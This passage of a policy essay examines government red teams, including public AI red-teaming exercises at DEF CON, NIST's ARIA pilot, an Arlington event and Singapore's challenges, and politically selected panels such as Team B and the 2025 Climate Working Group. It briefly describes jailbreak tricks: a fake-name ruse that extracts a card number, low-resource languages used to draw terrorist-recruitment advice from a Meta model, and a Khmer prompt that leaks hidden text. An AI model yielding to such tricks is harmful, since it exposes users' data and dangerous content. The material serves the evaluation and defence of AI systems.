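A randomised trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 took the opposite approach to background, recruiting 153 novices. They attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory, some with the internet and AI models from mid-2025, the rest with the internet alone. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core sequence, against nearly 7 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences too.

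Random assignment made the two groups similar on average, so Hong and colleagues could attribute any large difference to the AI. Because the groups were similar, the trial can't show whether a biologist working with a programmer would have done better than either alone. RAND varied its teams' backgrounds but had too few teams to measure the effect. To measure what mixing adds, a government would have to randomise the composition of the teams and use enough teams of each kind to separate the effect of the mix from the effect of a few capable people.

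### Novelists as red-teamers

The most varied teams include people with no technical knowledge of the threat. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 2001 blamed them partly on a failure of imagination. To help address this, the Analytic Red Cell at the new US Department of Homeland Security brought in people from many occupations, including the thriller writer Brad Meltzer, to think up ways terrorists might strike. A 2004 paper from the unit considered how terrorists might exploit a hurricane.

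A paper like that might lead an emergency planner to put guards on an evacuation route. Meltzer's participation is well known, but it is hard to tell what a novelist contributed that a police officer would not have, or whether any planner acted on the work.

The French armed forces ministry made a more sustained attempt. Its Defence Innovation Agency worked with Université PSL, a Paris university, to assemble a Red Team of science-fiction writers and illustrators, who imagined conflicts between 2030 and 2060. In one scenario, people displaced by rising seas form a pirate nation. In another, citizens live inside personalised versions of reality, and the army struggles to evacuate a city because its inhabitants disagree about what is happening. The writers worked with scientists and military staff, so the ministry did not rely on the writers alone for scientific knowledge.

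The ministry published some of the scenarios as books and kept others secret. The published ones are evidence that the writers could describe futures in more human detail than most planning documents do, but not that anyone bought different equipment or changed a plan because of them. The public can't know whether the secret ones had that effect.

Fiction can also mislead a red team, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although a suspension that follows an invasion can't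 be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Because novelists add this kind of detail as part of their work, a ministry can reasonably ask them which possibilities its planners have ignored, but it should ask somebody else how likely those possibilities are.

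## Open public tests of AI models run with governments

In autumn 2024, any adult living in the United States could sign up to attack AI models for a government research programme, even without a clearance, a degree or a job in computing. Public exercises like this one recruit far more widely than the teams governments assemble from weapons scientists, programmers or novelists.

The practical argument for open public tests is that people use the same few models in more languages and situations than any panel of experts could cover. A vetted specialist can judge whether a model's advice about a virus is dangerous, but may not notice that an answer in Hindi repeats an insult about someone's caste. The democratic argument is that people who live with these systems have a claim to help decide which answers count as harmful. This argument would hold even if the public found nothing new. *Red-Teaming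 in the Public Interest*, a 2025 study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, quotes an organiser who thought that a broad range of people should keep redefining safety.

Critics answer that people with only an hour will try whatever is easiest, that their skill will vary widely, and that nobody can compare the results afterwards. How far these criticisms apply depends a good deal on how the organisers design the exercise.

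### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading AI developers would open their models to public attack at DEF CON, a hacker conference, that August. The organisers counted about 2,200 participants. In 50-minute turns at laptops, participants could attack models from eight companies without knowing which company's model they were using. The organisers set challenges, such as getting a model to state something false or reveal a hidden credit card number, and judges reviewed the submissions. The organisers also brought in community-college students to join the conference's usual hackers.

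One student got a model to reveal a credit card number it had on file by telling it that the number was his name, then asking what his name was. The trick needed no technical knowledge, which supports inviting the public. But it was also quick, and an exercise full of quick tricks would leave harder attacks untried.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared public accounts of six exercises, including DEF CON. Crowds had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task and mostly tried harms that were easy to produce, so more complicated ones may have gone untested. Handpicked experts had fewer limits on time and computing power, and sometimes had a version of the model without safeguards. In two cases their testing lasted six or seven months before release. The experts explored risks in more detail, but the risks they chose reflected who had selected them as testers.

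The crowds in this comparison had less time as well as less expertise, so it doesn't show that members of the public are shallow testers. Feffer and colleagues note that none of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and plenty of resources. They think such a crowd might explore more widely, though it would still need specialists to judge the more dangerous answers. They also suggest mixing crowds with experts, but don't claim to know the right balance.

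The DEF CON organisers published their analysis in 2024. Its effect on policy is hard to separate from plans the White House already had. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and required agencies to write guidelines for it. His administration had backed the conference event, so the order and the event probably had a common cause. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

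### Film spoilers and travel advice

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, ran a slower public exercise online in September and October 2024, as part of a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Participants did not have to travel or stop after 50 minutes, as people at the DEF CON event did. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit whose leaders had helped to run that event, recruited the participants. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled. Any US resident over 18 could join, but the organisers specifically invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers.

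Participants attacked three models in three invented settings. They tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner ignore a user's allergies or other requirements, and a travel adviser confidently state falsehoods. NIST's examples of such falsehoods included a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. An attack could also succeed by making an application withhold harmless information it should have given.

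The television task stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. It let NIST test whether an application could keep a secret without giving a real one to hundreds of strangers, which removes one of the main reasons for keeping the public out. But a developer may guard a show's ending much less carefully than instructions for a weapon. Getting the ending therefore shows that a certain kind of attack can work, but doesn't show that it would work on important information.

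Participants filled in questionnaires for NIST about how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, and annotators separately reviewed the conversations. The annotators made 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules (NIST, 2025). They answered yes in 185 and no in 445, and couldn't tell in the remaining 111. Yes made up 29 per cent of the definite answers, but only 18 per cent in a smaller set of judgements that NIST describes as calibrated. The two sets may not cover the same conversations, but the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as the models' failure rate.

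The same annotators also reviewed conversations from two other parts of the pilot. In one, NIST ran a fixed list of prompts. In the other, ordinary users tried to plan a meal or a trip and weren't asked to break anything. NIST then combined annotators' and users' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published an example for each task:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Public red team | Ordinary users |
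|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns readers not to compare one application with another, because each did a different task. Comparisons between the three kinds of test on the same application are also rough, since the tests used somewhat different questions. Each method gave the highest score for one application. A government that had used only the public red team would have got a fairly reassuring score for the meal planner. Yet the meal planner did badly on about eight prompts that anyone could have typed, such as a request for barbecue recipes for someone with a nut allergy. Public red-teaming seems worth adding to cheaper tests but a poor replacement for them.

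*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in November 2025, a year after the contest. The whole pilot covered seven applications from five organisations. NIST had said in its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) that the programme might eventually lead to guidelines and methods of measurement, and it has produced a method of measurement. NIST said it would next improve the scoring, for example by showing how uncertain each score is. It did not announce a new standard. ARIA was never a certification scheme (GovCIO Media & Research, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*), so no product could pass or fail.

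### The report from Arlington

Uneven skill is the easiest of the critics' complaints to address, because an organiser can admit everyone and then see who performs well. Humane Intelligence invited the 30 highest scorers from the ARIA contest to a second exercise in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024, held alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security.

One of the 30 had a doctorate in the humanities and wrote in a Williams College blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, that developers now had to worry about people whose expertise was in rhetoric. A recruiter choosing from CVs would probably not have picked this person to attack office software. As in Hong and Page's simulation, though, the top scorers may all have used similar methods. The organisers hoped that entrants from many backgrounds would differ enough to avoid this, but it's hard to tell whether they did.

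Two teams of participants tested products that four companies had submitted, including software that makes videos from text and software that answers questions about a user's documents. They had to produce failures in six categories of risk taken from the government's own guidance, a NIST framework for generative AI. They also had to judge whether the framework was useful for this testing.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 people attended and found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. WIRED, which broke the story in August 2025, reported that some participants used Russian, Gujarati, Marathi and Telugu to get a Meta model to explain how to join terrorist groups. They also found that some categories in NIST's framework were too loosely defined to use. The finding about the framework may have been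 more valuable to NIST, because it could rewrite its own framework without anyone's permission.

The government never released the report. The Williams College participant, who had helped write it, confirmed this in a post called *unofficial publication* (2025) and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025, when the presidency changed hands. WIRED's unnamed sources said the report was one of several AI documents held back for fear of a clash with the incoming administration. One of them said publishing papers had been difficult even under Biden.

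That explanation is plausible but incomplete. NIST published the ARIA results ten months into Trump's term, so it had not abandoned the whole subject. A report that criticised the agency's framework and discussed named companies' products may have been harder to release than the ARIA results, which dealt with topics such as barbecue recipes. The new administration was not against this sort of test either. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

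The companies that supplied the products presumably learned about their own weaknesses, and participants talked to officials from NIST, the US cybersecurity agency and the White House at the event, so some of the findings may have reached people who could use them. But other companies relying on the framework didn't learn about its faults until a journalist reported them ten months later.

### Everyday questions in Asian languages

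Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a project with Humane Intelligence at almost the same time and published a report within three months. The project tested AI models for cultural bias and recruited participants in two stages.

In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries for the first stage of a test of AI models. A partner institute in each country helped to find them. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), Japan's six came from two universities, a national research institute, the country's AI safety institute and an industry body. The second stage, in December, was much closer to a public exercise, with 308 people from seven countries taking part online over 12 days.

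In workshops before the event, the experts discussed which biases mattered most in their own countries. China's group chose gender, national identity and geography, and India's chose gender, religion and caste. Feffer and colleagues would call these "dissentive" risks, meaning that people disagree about what counts as harm, as they do about hate speech. "Consentive" risks are those everyone recognises, such as leaking private data. The distinction helps explain when a government needs a varied group of public testers. An engineer in California can tell that a password has leaked, but not whether a remark about people from a certain Chinese province is an insult.

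IMDA told participants to behave like ordinary users instead of attackers. It hid the names of the four models behind codenames so that nobody could favour or punish a company. Participants scored points for covering several kinds of bias, for avoiding repetition and for getting a biased answer with a single prompt. Rewarding variety addressed the tendency Feffer and colleagues had found in crowds to keep repeating an attack that works. But rewarding single prompts gave participants a reason to avoid long conversations, in which subtler biases might emerge.

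Trained annotators then decided which submissions to accept, following a written guide to borderline cases. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) reports that they accepted 1,335 of the experts' 2,209 submissions (60 per cent) and 1,887 of the online participants' 3,104 (61 per cent).

On this evidence, the wider group recognised biased answers as well as the experts did. The experts produced about 25 accepted submissions each, compared with six for each online participant, but the online group could log in for a few minutes and leave, so the difference may reflect effort more than skill. The acceptance rate also does not measure how hard the problems were to find, and both groups may have been collecting easy ones.

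The experts got 86 per cent of their successes with a single prompt, often by asking for something that sounded like a compliment, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people. These easy attacks mattered because a harmful answer that one friendly question can produce will reach many more users than one that takes a skilled attacker three days. The criticism that the public makes only shallow attempts is therefore much more serious for a test of weapons knowledge than for a test of everyday bias.

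IMDA called its findings indicative. It reported that 69 per cent of the experts' successes were in regional languages and 31 per cent in English, and took this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. It acknowledged that participants' command of each language had some influence on the result. These figures are also shares of all successes, not success rates, so the models could have been equally biased in English and regional languages if participants made more than twice as many attempts in regional languages.

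IMDA published the report in February 2025. Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* says its purpose was to point out blind spots to developers. IMDA said it would turn the data into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can put to any model, because human testing and annotation take so much labour. India's national AI programme was considering a similar exercise in more Indian languages. These modest consequences change how people test models, but it is less clear whether any developer changed a model or any government changed a rule.

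### Making results comparable

Comparing the number of successes at these events would be meaningless, because the 139 in Arlington were new attack methods and the 1,335 in Singapore were individual biased answers, many presumably of the same kind.

Singapore's second challenge, in 2026, was better suited to comparison. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. Each application held hidden text that participants had to obtain to succeed, so no annotator had to decide whether an answer was offensive. The organisers based the points for each of the seven tasks on how many people had solved it.

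IMDA's early findings, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), describe a participant who needed 58 techniques and over an hour to get the text from an application in English. In Khmer, the same application revealed it at once when asked whether it knew any special words. This result comes from one person, who may have attempted the English version first and learned from it. IMDA also found that an application could refuse a prompt and then comply when someone repeated it. A fair comparison between languages therefore needs many attempts with the same prompt, which visitors competing for prizes have little reason to make. IMDA promised a full report later in the year.

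NIST has described a larger competition in which participants attacked several leading models. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer. Researchers later tried the attacks on other models and in other settings, and some families of attack worked across many of them. This division of labour works well because the public supplies a variety of attacks that a small team might not think of, and researchers then run the same attacks on every model under the same conditions.

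Fixed targets and rules make results easier to compare, but they limit what participants can report. Someone who notices that an AI travel adviser is rude to disabled users earns nothing in a contest about false information. NIST partly dealt with this by asking participants in a questionnaire whether they had produced any harm outside their assigned task. The answers are useful only if somebody reads them and can add a new task.

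### Who sets the questions

Singh and colleagues think the public should have much more influence. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, including DEF CON, and found that organisers generally invited people to test systems that companies had already built but seldom gave them a say in systems still under development. They ask whether these exercises protect the public or treat it as a resource for companies. Their criticism is more credible because one of the two organisations behind the study had helped to host the DEF CON event and had little to gain by belittling public exercises.

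Singapore's workshops partly answered this objection by letting participants choose which biases to test for, though not which models to test. A government could answer the rest by inviting the public to join a decision-support red team before a system exists. If a benefits office were planning to buy a chatbot, it could ask claimants to look for problems in the plan before it signed a contract. They might accept a chatbot for questions about opening hours but say that nobody should have to use one to dispute a stopped payment.

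Singh and colleagues also value public events as education, because people who have made a model fail may trust it less blindly. Governments can reasonably fund events for this purpose, but they should be clear that education is the aim, because an event that teaches 2,000 people to doubt chatbots may produce very little that an official can act on.

### A model for repeated exercises

Kennedy and colleagues want governments to make such exercises a regular part of overseeing AI. In their proposal, a public body works with an outside organiser and recruits testers from across a country or region. Companies that build applications on other firms' models submit their products for testing. Many of these companies are small and trust that the original developer has made the model safe. The exercises would give them testing they could not otherwise afford. The public body would make sure the tests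 served more than commercial interests.

Several of the proposal's authors work for Humane Intelligence, and one works for IMDA, so they are judging exercises that their own organisations ran. They describe the design of all three exercises in some detail but give almost no figures for the results. The NIST and IMDA reports give some figures, but outsiders have only journalists' accounts of the event in Arlington. Kennedy and colleagues still call the American agency involved an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

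The main difficulty for their proposal is that they expect a public partner to protect the public interest, yet it was apparently the public partner that withheld the report. Working with a private company wouldn't necessarily have been better. Feffer and colleagues found that organisers had published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases they studied, and that none of the exercises had led a developer to cancel a model's release.

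Regular exercises would help show whether models were improving if some of the tasks stayed the same. Singapore has held two challenges, but the first tested for bias and the second for data leakage, so the second cannot show whether the biases found in the first remain. Repeating tasks makes the event duller and the report less newsworthy, and a company may train its next model on them. An organiser could keep some tasks unpublished to prevent such training.

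The government and the outside organiser need to agree on the terms of publication before anyone signs up. The government could give companies a set period to fix the problems participants find, after which the organiser could publish even if the government did not want to. The volunteers in Arlington, who spent two days on their attacks and then wrote them up, had no such right.

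## Selection: when the choice of members decides the finding

Members of the public who join an open test are mostly self-selected. In most other red teams, an official or adviser chooses the members, and someone who already knows the candidates' views can often predict what the team will find.

An official who wants to hear one side of a question can tell a team to argue that side, whatever its members think, or she can pick people who already hold that view and ask for their opinion. The two papers might contain the same arguments, but a reader should treat them differently.

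If an official tells a team which side to argue, readers can learn nothing from its conclusion, because the team would have reached it whatever the evidence showed. Readers who know this will look only at the team's arguments. Members picked for their views offer genuine dissent and will probably argue with more conviction. But they present their conclusion as an honest judgement of the evidence, so readers may treat their agreement as further evidence, even though they were chosen because they already agreed.

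Suppose that 20 of the 100 specialists in a field think an official assessment is wrong (the numbers are invented). If someone draws five names at random, the chance that all five are doubters is about 1 in 5,000, so a panel of five doubters would be a good reason to suspect that doubt was far more common than anyone had thought. If an official picks five doubters, they are certain to agree whether the field contains 20 doubters or 90, so their agreement is no evidence of how common doubt is. Their arguments may still be good, but the reader has to check them or find somebody who can. A red team's report should therefore state who chose the members and whether the choice depended on their views.

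### Team B

In the 1970s the US intelligence agencies regularly produced a joint judgement on Soviet nuclear forces, called a National Intelligence Estimate. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens who reviewed the agencies' work, thought these estimates kept understating Soviet progress. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the board's chairman wrote to President Ford in August 1975 to propose a "competitive analysis". William Colby, then director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate the agencies were already writing. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

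The agencies' own analysts became the A Team. The B Team consisted of about 16 outside experts in three panels, who could see the same secret data. One panel studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. The third became so notorious that "Team B" now usually means that panel alone. Members of the advisory board, which had complained about the estimates, helped to form all three panels and took an active part in choosing their members.

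Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the objectives panel. Its members included Thomas Wolf, John Vogt, William Van Cleave and Daniel Graham, a retired general who had proposed adding artificial dissent to unanimous estimates in 1974 and had since run the Defense Intelligence Agency. Among the panel's advisers were Paul Wolfowitz, then an arms-control official, and Paul Nitze, a founder of the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for stronger defences against the Soviet Union. Several of these outsiders had spent much of their careers in government, and they differed from the agencies mainly in their view of the Soviet Union.

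The panel had twelve weeks. In its report, since released by the CIA, it admitted that this was too little time and that the work had flaws, but said it was confident in its criticisms. Its main charge was "mirror-imaging", meaning that American analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The official American view was that neither side could win such a war, so each built weapons to deter the other. Pipes and his colleagues believed Soviet leaders were preparing to fight a nuclear war and win it. They cited large, accurate missiles suited to destroying American missile silos and an unusually extensive civil defence programme. They also rejected the agencies' view that Soviet strategy was largely a defensive response to a history of invasions.

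Some of the panel's claims were specific enough to check. It described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, and said factories would probably have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Others were almost impossible to refute. The panel objected that the agencies were treating the chance of an advanced Soviet programme for finding submarines as zero, but the US Navy had refused to give either team its data on Soviet detection methods.

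### What later evidence showed

In 1984 the Soviet Union had 235 Backfires, fewer than half as many as the panel had predicted. Raymond Garthoff of the Brookings Institution, a former intelligence analyst, reviewed the records after the government had declassified most of them. He concluded that virtually all the panel's criticisms of the estimates had been wrong. The panel's mistaken corrections to specific points had always made the Soviet threat look larger. People with the same blind spots are likely to make errors in the same direction, and nobody on this panel had much reason to look for those errors.

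Pipes never accepted that verdict. In 2003 he said the panel had addressed only whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from America's, and that later evidence had proved it did. The historian Derek Leebaert agreed that Russian sources supported the panel on the main issues, but accepted that its report contained mistakes.

The political scientist Richard Betts has explained how both camps can claim to have been right. Soviet military doctrine was to attack and seek every advantage if war came, and hardly anyone in Washington disputed this. But there were also many signs that Soviet leaders would do almost anything to avoid a war. Pipes and his colleagues had good evidence about how Soviet generals planned to fight, but they didn't separate it from what Soviet politicians wanted. A panel member who took the other side might have insisted on the distinction at an early meeting.

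Some of the panel's advice is sensible even if its numbers were wrong. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with warning against mirror-imaging and against studying each Soviet weapon in isolation. An analyst can take both warnings seriously and still conclude that the threat is smaller than the panel thought.

### Why the technical panels did better

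The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the discussions on the two technical questions the most rewarding. Both sides made concessions, and the panels "clearly made a constructive contribution". The discussion of Soviet objectives involved little give-and-take on the broader issues, although Pipes's panel offered some useful criticism of technical intelligence.

The advisory board had helped to choose all three panels, so its involvement alone can't explain the difference. The questions probably mattered too. People who disagree about the Kremlin can still look at the same missile test data and find the mistake in a calculation of accuracy. A country's objectives have to be inferred from many ambiguous facts, which leaves much more room for what each member already believes. Paul Warnke, another arms-control official, thought nobody could produce a useful "independent" analysis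 of such a subject. He added that the panel's members had all made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm. Three panels are too few to show how much of the trouble came from the question and how much from the people.

The committee deliberately didn't judge whose estimates were correct, so its praise for the technical panels concerned how they had worked. American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy for the late 1970s and early 1980s turned out to be significantly too high. The Soviet Union did build missiles that could land within about 220 metres of a target, but it didn't deploy them until 1988. The committee's public summary doesn't give the accuracy panel's conclusions, so we can't tell from it whether the panel contributed to this error.

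The agencies also handled the exercise badly. They sent relatively junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Nobody closely supervised the objectives panel, which spent much of its time attacking estimates from earlier years, although the advisory board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The exercise also cast the agencies as doves, though their analysts held a wide range of views. Someone leaked garbled accounts of the dispute to the press.

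### The case for a one-sided panel

The committee thought outside review of the estimates was legitimate, but said the choice of members for the objectives panel had made its outcome "predetermined". Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies already had ways to record dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than the CIA did. He thought outsiders with known views had intimidated people with more balanced judgement. He also objected that the exercise aimed at a worst-case analysis. That has its uses, but the president also needs to know what is likely.

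Two other senators on the committee defended the panel. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that its purpose was to find out why the estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. He said a similar exercise in 1962 might have called for analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. Another argument in the panel's defense was that critics would call any panel biased if they disliked its findings.

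Malcolm Wallop objected to the committee's whole approach, arguing that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate. By his account, the agencies first wrongly predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles. When the Soviet Union approached that number, they wrongly said that it was unlikely to exceed the American total by much.

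Wallop's history explains why the advisory board wanted a challenge, and he is right that a fair procedure can produce a bad estimate. But readers in 1976 had to decide how much to trust the panel without knowing how many bombers there would be in 1984, and it would have helped to know how the board had chosen the panel's members. Moynihan's argument is sound as long as readers treat such a report as one side's case and read it beside the other's. The two sides met formally three times, but the public heard about the exercise mostly through one-sided leaks.

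The panel's influence is still disputed. *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*, a list of released documents, dates the panel's report to 1 December 1976 and the agencies' estimate to 21 December. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected a press claim that the panel had completely reversed the estimate. But Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, finds that the panel's conclusions did influence American estimates of Soviet intentions. In February 1978 Moynihan said the panel's view had gone "from heresy to respectability". Bush, who had approved the exercise, later concluded that this way of working lent itself to manipulation.

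### The Policy Counter Terrorism Evaluation Group

After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's policy office set up a small team called the Policy Counter Terrorism Evaluation Group to re-examine intelligence about links between terrorist groups and the states that might support them. Officials there suspected that the intelligence agencies were missing such links, and in 2002 the office briefed senior officials on supposed ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The commission that investigated the attacks later found no evidence that the two had worked together on operations. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the policy office had broken no law but had acted inappropriately by passing on alternative assessments without clearly showing where they departed from the agencies' consensus.

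This was worse in one respect than the 1976 exercise. Team B called its report an alternative view, so readers knew there was another one.

Moran (2021), in *Red Team or Red Herring?*, compares the two exercises. He describes the later one as a policy-based red team that failed to help the agencies avoid an intelligence failure before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But he also argues that the story outsiders told about the group was a red herring that prevented an accurate assessment of what the group had done, and so helped to distort intelligence reform after the war.

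His claim is plausible. The agencies themselves wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. A reformer who believed a few people at the Pentagon had corrupted the intelligence might pay too little attention to how the agencies made that mistake. An exaggerated account of a biased team can therefore draw scrutiny away from the organisation the team was supposed to challenge.

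Moran concludes that the case gives further reason to doubt that red teams are useful in a policy setting. The doubt is reasonable, because a policy office usually has a preferred answer and its red team works for people who hold it. But scholars write about these two exercises because they ended in public quarrels. A red team that quietly improved a policy office's plan would attract much less attention, so famous cases probably make the method look worse than it is.

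### The Climate Working Group

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions and for much other climate policy. In 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, invited five researchers to review the science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five question prevailing climate science and policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Records later showed that the group had met in secret at least 18 times.

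The group published its report on 29 July 2025. It concluded that warming caused by carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive policies to limit it might do more harm than good. The same day, EPA proposed to rescind the endangerment finding. The government had not disclosed the group's existence until then, according to Volcovici in *U.S. federal court says Energy Department climate group violated law*.

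In their defence, the authors said they had worked independently. They had accepted the job on condition that no official would edit their work, and they wrote that the department had kept its promise. Nobody seems to have shown otherwise. But an official who has chosen five people whose opinions are already public has little need to edit their work. The department had its own reviewers comment on the draft, and Curry said that several of the comments were very useful and led to a number of fairly minor changes.

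The department said it had convened the group to bring "clarity and balance" to the subject, and that its critics wanted to silence scientists for pointing out that climate science was far from settled. This resembles Moynihan's argument, since a panel of dissenters may restore balance to a debate that one view dominates. *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco* (Maize, 2026) is otherwise scathing but accepts part of the department's defense. Maize calls the five members credentialed and credible and thinks they balance scientists who regard climate change as a threat to humanity's existence. But he argues that Wright could have appointed them alongside their opponents and members of the public, and let EPA weigh their views.

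The argument also applies less well to the working group than to Team B. Before they finished, Pipes and his colleagues had to face the analysts they were criticising. Climate scientists outside the department couldn't respond to the working group before publication because they didn't know about the group.

More than 85 scientists and other experts later published a 459-page reply, about three times as long as the report, calling the report biased, full of errors and unfit to guide policy. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the evidence separately and, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, found that the case for harm had grown stronger since 2009. A large number of signatures doesn't settle a scientific question, and the people who organise a reply also choose whom to ask. But the critics gave detailed reasons that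 other specialists could check, and the Academies' review supported them on the main point.

### The law on balanced committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets rules for outside groups that advise US federal agencies. Their meetings and records must normally be open to the public, and their members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints. On 12 August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, claiming that the Energy Department had broken these rules.

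The department replied that the law exempts groups "assembled to exchange facts or information" with an official. In September, Judge William Young rejected this defence in *Order* (2025). He thought the exemption suited arrangements such as a White House programme that had invited an entirely new group every two weeks to exchange views. Wright's group had five fixed members and had written a report. It had also urged an approach to climate policy that recognised the possible benefits of carbon dioxide as well as the risks, which Young thought any reasonable jury would regard as advice. But he refused to issue an emergency order because the plaintiffs could still challenge EPA's final decision.

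In December the Justice Department stopped contesting the claim that the government had broken the law, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. Judge Young ruled against the Energy Department on 30 January 2026. Maize quotes him as explaining that the violations were "now established as a matter of law" because the department had not denied the specific allegations, including the lack of fair balance.

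The plaintiffs won their claim about the committee's balance because the department didn't answer it. Young never had to compare the members' opinions with those of climate scientists in general, or decide how many defenders of the mainstream view would have been enough, so the ruling gives the next official little guidance on how to choose a balanced committee.

The judgment also had limited practical effect. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that Young considered the harm remedied once the government released the group's records. The Los Angeles Times reports that the department was pleased that Young had not stopped it from using the report or keeping it online.

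### Useful to the person who chose it

At first, the working group's report was very useful to EPA. EPA cited it 22 times in its proposal, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* says the proposal's scientific argument relied heavily on a draft the group had given Wright in May.

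The released emails help explain why the report suited the proposal so well. On 14 April an Energy Department appointee sent the members the passages of the Clean Air Act most relevant to EPA's decision, to help them target their work. Five days later an official told them that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. On 24 April they learned that EPA would wait for their report and include it in its rulemaking.

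The Environmental Defense Fund selected these emails to support its own case. EPA told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with the group. Young found no persuasive evidence that EPA had broken the advisory-committee law, but that doesn't rule out contact. In any case, few red teams get such clear information about what a decision-maker needs and when.

EPA nevertheless dropped the report before making its decision final. In February 2026 its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* repealed the finding and the vehicle standards on the ground that the Clean Air Act did not authorise the agency to regulate emissions in response to global climate change. In a footnote quoted in Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, EPA wrote that it was not relying on the report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". The critics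 had apparently changed the agency's reasoning but not its decision. In April 2025 a member of the group had circulated an essay that, in the member's view, explained well why the administration might prefer to act without a scientific paper, as it eventually did.

A red team whose members agree with the commissioning official is likely to produce work he can use. They understand what he wants to do, accept the limits of his powers and recommend nothing that would embarrass him. A fair-minded team may tell him to abandon his plan, which is much harder to act on. So a government that judges red teams by how many of their recommendations officials adopt will tend to rate highly the teams that officials picked for agreeing with them. Adoption is better evidence of quality when the official did not want to hear the finding.

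### What would reduce the problem

Governments could require every panel to be balanced. The Senate committee recommended in 1978 that groups of outside experts be "broadly representative". The advisory-committee law already requires balance, but it exempts committees made up entirely of federal employees and those that the CIA sets up or uses, so it would not have prevented Team B. Enforcement is also slow. Young's judgment came six months after the climate report appeared and four months after the public comment period on EPA's proposal closed.

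Balance is also hard to define. A panel with equal numbers of supporters and critics makes a field look evenly divided even if it isn't. If seats follow the distribution of opinion among specialists, a small minority that is right may get none. Wallop feared that mechanisms for reaching consensus would produce carefully hedged estimates, but a red team doesn't need consensus. Its job is to challenge the official assessment, so most of its members can reasonably be critics, provided that at least one person knows the case for that assessment and is willing to argue it.

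The analysts who wrote the assessment could nominate one member of the red team. If the CIA had named one member of Pipes's panel, it could have chosen somebody to insist on the distinction between how Soviet generals would fight and what their leaders wanted. The CIA might also have named somebody who would obstruct the work, so the commissioning official should ask for several names and choose one. The analysts shouldn't choose the critics, because they would have an incentive to pick weak ones.

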